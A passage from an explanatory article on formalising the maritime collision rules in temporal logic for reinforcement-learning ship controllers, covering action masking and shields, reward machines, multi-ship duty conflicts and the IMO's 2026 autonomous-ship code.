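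> G( lasting crossing ⟹ ( F[0,130] starboard turn ∧ F[60,200] ¬collision possible ) )

In words, whenever a lasting crossing begins, the give-way ship must turn within 130 seconds. The two ships must also be off their collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds.

Each term needs its own definition. A crossing requires three things at once: a collision is possible, the other ship is between 5° and 112.5° to the right of the bow, and it is heading to the left. A collision is possible if the ships would come too close within 420 seconds at roughly their present speeds, and passing within about two lengths of the other ship counts as too close. A starboard turn is a change of course of at least 20° to the right. "Lasting" has a formula too:

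> lasting crossing = ¬crossing now ∧ G[10,60] crossing

The simulation moves in ten-second steps, so this is true only at the step just before a crossing starts, and only if the crossing would continue for a minute. The rule therefore triggers once per encounter, and does not trigger when ships line up only for a moment.

For example, two ships approach the same point at right angles, each at 6 metres a second. The crossing begins when each is 2,520 metres from that point, seven minutes away. The give-way ship has 130 seconds, or about 780 metres of travel, to make its turn.

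The rule for the stand-on ship uses a third operator, U, for "until":

> G( stand-on ⟹ ( no turning U ¬stand-on ) )

The ship must not turn until it stops being the stand-on vessel. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses the same formalisation and points out that the three give-way rules share one structure and differ mainly in their parameters.

### Numbers the law does not give

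*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), on road traffic, separates two jobs. Codification writes a legal sentence as logic, and concretisation fixes what its terms mean. For ships the second job is much more contestable. The COLREGS ask for action in ample time, with due regard to good seamanship, and for a turn that other ships can notice, but they do not attach numbers to these phrases. An engineer has to choose some:

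| Legal idea | Krasowski and Althoff's choice |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision | Passing too close within 420 seconds |
| Ample time | A turn within 130 seconds |
| A noticeable turn | At least 20° |
| Head-on, not crossing | Within 5° of directly ahead and of opposite course |
| Keeping course | A change of less than 10° |

The table has no row for good seamanship because no single measurement captures it. An experienced officer might turn earlier in fog or leave more room for a ship that is handling badly, but these formulas include neither adjustment.

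The choices affect what the ships do. With a horizon of 300 seconds instead of 420, the rule in the example would take effect at 1,800 metres. A bigger problem arises if two manufacturers choose differently. One ship's software might classify an encounter as head-on, which requires both ships to turn, while the other's classifies it as a crossing and holds course. Krasowski and Althoff guard against this by assuming that the other ship will hold its course even in a head-on encounter, so their own ship turns further.

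### Computing the lawful actions first

At each step, a program outside the learner places the situation in one of six states and computes the permitted actions:

| State | What the learner may choose |
|---|---|
| No encounter | Any of seven accelerations with any of seven turning rates |
| Stand-on | Only to keep course and speed |
| Head-on, crossing or overtaking | Only turns that the program has checked |
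| Emergency | Only the emergency controller's action |

For two ships, Krasowski and Althoff prove that the stand-on, head-on, crossing and overtaking states cannot overlap.

In a crossing, the program simulates every right turn sharp enough to change course by 20° in 40 seconds. A turning rate of 0.012 radians a second, for example, gives about 28°. A turn passes if the ships stay apart throughout and are no longer on a collision course at the end. If none passes, the program extends the manoeuvre in 40-second steps, either turning further or going straight, up to a total of 200 seconds. The learner then picks from the manoeuvres that passed. Krasowski and Althoff call this action masking and use it both during and after training.

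These checks assume that the other ship also obeys the law, and the emergency state covers the case where it doesn't. The program calculates every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes at speeds up to 10 metres a second and accelerations up to 0.045 metres per second squared. A ship within these limits could be 81 metres to the side of its course after one minute and about 730 metres after three. If the learner's ship could meet it anywhere in that area by holding course, the emergency controller takes over. The controller usually steers behind the other ship, but it turns 90° if the other ship is coming from almost straight ahead, and speeds up if a short burst of speed is certain to get it clear of a ship behind it.

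A give-way ship could in principle have no lawful turn available, for example because the program detected the encounter too late. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the parameters by hand to avoid this, but they leave to future work a proof that a lawful turn always exists. They also cannot prove that the emergency manoeuvre minimises the risk of collision, because the COLREGS do not define what minimising that risk means. Their proof covers compliance with their formal version of the rules and does not rule out a collision.

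### Collisions with and without the limits

Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 dangerous encounters, then trained ten copies of each of three agents on 70% of them and tested on the rest. All three agents received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 50 for a collision. The second also received a penalty based on the other ship's distance, direction and approach speed, as in earlier research on collision rules. The third had both that penalty and the limits on its actions.

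| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per trip | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 566 s |
| Collision and rule penalties | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 544 s |
| Limits during training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 647 s |
| Rule penalties in training, limits only in testing | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 702 s |

(Every ten-second step in which a stand-on ship breaks its duty counts as a violation, so one encounter can produce several.)

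The limits eliminated violations and collisions in about 6,000 test runs. The agent with limits reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the agent with rule penalties, and its trips took 19% longer. That seems a good trade-off for a cargo ship.

The penalties probably failed because the reward for arriving could outweigh them. If a bolder manoeuvre brings five more arrivals and three more collisions per 100 trips, it earns 250 in reward and loses 150 in penalties, so training reinforces it. Both agents without limits also collided in around 5% of training episodes, and this rate hardly fell over three million steps.

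The last row of the table shows a risk of adding legal checks to a policy after training. The agent complied, but it reached its goal only about half as often as before, probably because the forced detours took it into situations it had rarely seen in training.

The loss was much smaller in 49 easier encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast, where the same agent's success rate fell from 84.7% to 82.4%. Without limits, the agent with rule penalties committed slightly more violations than the agent without penalties (0.82 per trip against 0.75). Each agent collided in 0.41% of runs, or about two in 490, so this test shows little about how well the limits prevent collisions in real traffic.

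### Shields, reward machines and normative supervisors

The ship controller is a specialised version of a shield, a general method that Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). An engineer supplies a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. A program then works out which situations could make a violation unavoidable, and the shield blocks any action that leads to one. It either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. Because the shield does not depend on how the learner works, an engineer can retrain or replace the learner without rewriting the shield. In the paper's experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, whereas the ships reached their goals slightly less often. Lawful detours take time, so a shield should not generally be expected to improve performance.

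Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keep the law in the reward function. A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task. Events move the task from one stage to the next, and each stage has its own reward. For a crossing, the stages might be "no encounter", "must turn" and "clear". The reward for a starboard turn would be 0 in the first stage and 10 in the second. The current stage is part of the learner's state, much as recording where the van went on Monday solved the depot's Monday-or-Tuesday problem. This makes a duty with several steps easier to learn, but the learner can still break it if another action brings more reward.

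Emery Neufeld and colleagues proposed a normative supervisor in 2021. Like a shield, it checks the learner's actions from outside, but it uses a logic designed for legal reasoning, in which a specific rule can override a general one. A stand-on ship, for example, must keep its course, but if the other ship fails to give way, an exception cancels that duty without creating a contradiction. If every available action breaks some norm, the supervisor selects the least bad actions. The researchers tested it on the video game Pac-Man, with norms against eating ghosts.

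An engineer can also write exceptions into the condition of a rule, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* suggests. The stand-on rule would then begin "if the ship is the stand-on vessel and there is no emergency". This is simpler when there are few exceptions. With dozens, every new exception means rewriting older rules, which makes the supervisor's logic more attractive.

### Three ships and conflicting duties

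Krasowski and Althoff limited their guarantee to two ships because the COLREGS define duties only between pairs. With three ships, one may have to hold its course for a ship overtaking it and turn right for another crossing its path. The law puts avoiding a collision first but does not specify which of the other duties takes priority.

Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, rank the rules only as far as the law does. Collision avoidance comes first, and the give-way and stand-on duties sit below it, unranked against each other. One course is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. In this invented example, 0 is full compliance and lower numbers are worse:

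| Course | Collision | Give-way | Stand-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Slow down | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Turn left | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Turning right is better than turning left, and better than holding course because it avoids the collision. Slowing down and turning right are both acceptable, because each does better than the other on one of the unranked duties. A weighted sum could be dangerous here. With a weight of 5 on the stand-on duty and 1 on the others, holding course scores −5, slowing down −6 and turning right −10, so the ship would hold course and collide to avoid breaking a lesser rule.

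The method does not use reinforcement learning. Each ship chooses a complete route, and no ship could do better by its own ranking if the others kept their routes. Seven simulated encounters with two to four ships produced no collisions and 13 rule violations. Lercher and colleagues audited every violation and found each one "forced", meaning that any route that improved compliance with the broken rule would have worsened compliance with a rule ranked above it or not ranked relative to it. In one encounter, each of three ships had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned right and broke their stand-on duties.

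This audit is useful to an accident investigator but lenient. Because the two duties are unranked, a ship can break either one to meet the other and still pass. In the three-ship encounter, the legal ranking alone allowed 102 stable combinations of routes. Passing the audit therefore shows that a ship had a legal reason for what it did, but not that it made the best choice.

A regulator could be stricter by adding priorities. The researchers prove that an added priority can only remove lawful outcomes. In a version of the encounter with a fishing vessel, requiring ships to meet their duties to that vessel first cut the lawful combinations from 92 to 50. This is an advantage over penalty weights, because a small change in a weight can make an entirely different plan optimal, as it did at the depot.

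The audit can also identify a ship that ignores the law. In four tests, one ship sailed straight to its goal at full speed, and the audit identified it as breaking the law in three. In the fourth, that ship was the stand-on vessel towards both others, so sailing straight was lawful.

Even ranking the duties involves interpretation. Krasowski and Althoff rank the stand-on duty below the give-way duties, while Lercher and colleagues argue that the COLREGS leave the order open. The order rarely matters with two ships, because each ship has only one role at a time.

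### Translating the law with language models

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, but language models can help. *TR2MTL* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to translate road traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which can express time limits and which Krasowski and Althoff also use.

Mistakes in such a translation can be hard to spot. The crossing rule requires the ships to be off their collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds after the rule triggers. If a translator wrote 0 in place of 60, the formula would look almost the same, but this part would usually be satisfied immediately and require nothing, because the ships are often not yet on a collision course when the rule triggers. Engineers can catch such errors by running the formula on recorded encounters and asking experienced sailors whether they agree with the results.

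A language model can also generate a figure for "ample time", such as 130 seconds, but that number is not in the regulations. A shipping authority has to accept it, or a court may later reject it.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof for two ships assumes open sea without obstacles or traffic lanes, an exact model of how the learner's own ship moves, and error-free observation of the other ship. It also assumes that no collision rule applies at the start.

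The limits on the other ship's movement matter just as much. If that ship can accelerate twice as fast as the model allows, even with the same top speed, it could be more than 1,000 metres off its course after three minutes, well outside the area the program checks. A designer can assume a more agile ship, but the emergency controller would then take over more often, and it was already in control 6% of the time in the constructed encounters. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which monitors compliance with the COLREGS under uncertainty, estimates other ships' possible movements from data. This is more realistic than one fixed limit, but dangerous manoeuvres are rare in traffic records, so an estimate could miss them.

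Some legal duties don't fit this approach even with a perfect model. A shield can sometimes enforce a total by keeping count. At the depot, 32 far deliveries take 5⅓ of the day's ten van-hours, so a shield could allow any trip until the dispatcher had spent 4⅔ van-hours on the near district, then block further near trips. But if a road closed that afternoon, the dispatcher would miss the floor of 32 even though the shield had worked as designed.

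Non-discrimination is harder still to encode, because someone must first define the groups, the outcome and the acceptable gap, as the housing settlement did for Meta. A duty to act reasonably may have no formula, and a court judges it afterwards, with facts the designer did not foresee.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It took effect for cargo ships on 1 July but is not mandatory. The code's text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), sets goals but does not prescribe the technology for meeting them. Autonomous ships should be as safe as conventional ones, their software should be explainable and auditable, and people must be able to take control in time to limit the danger. According to PortCalls'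 *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*, the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board.

One provision requires software to have an explicit "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. For Krasowski and Althoff's controller, that would be two engine-powered ships on the open sea. If a third ship joined the encounter, the controller would be outside its domain, and another system or a person would have to take over.

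The code also has a one-sentence provision on fairness: "Software should be designed and developed to prevent unintended bias." It does not define bias, so a designer would have to decide what to measure before writing any limit.

Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expected to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan how to gather experience with the voluntary code. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. It could use that time to decide which duty takes priority when three ships meet. However, Lercher and colleagues note that an earlier IMO review concluded that the COLREGS should keep as much of their current content as possible.
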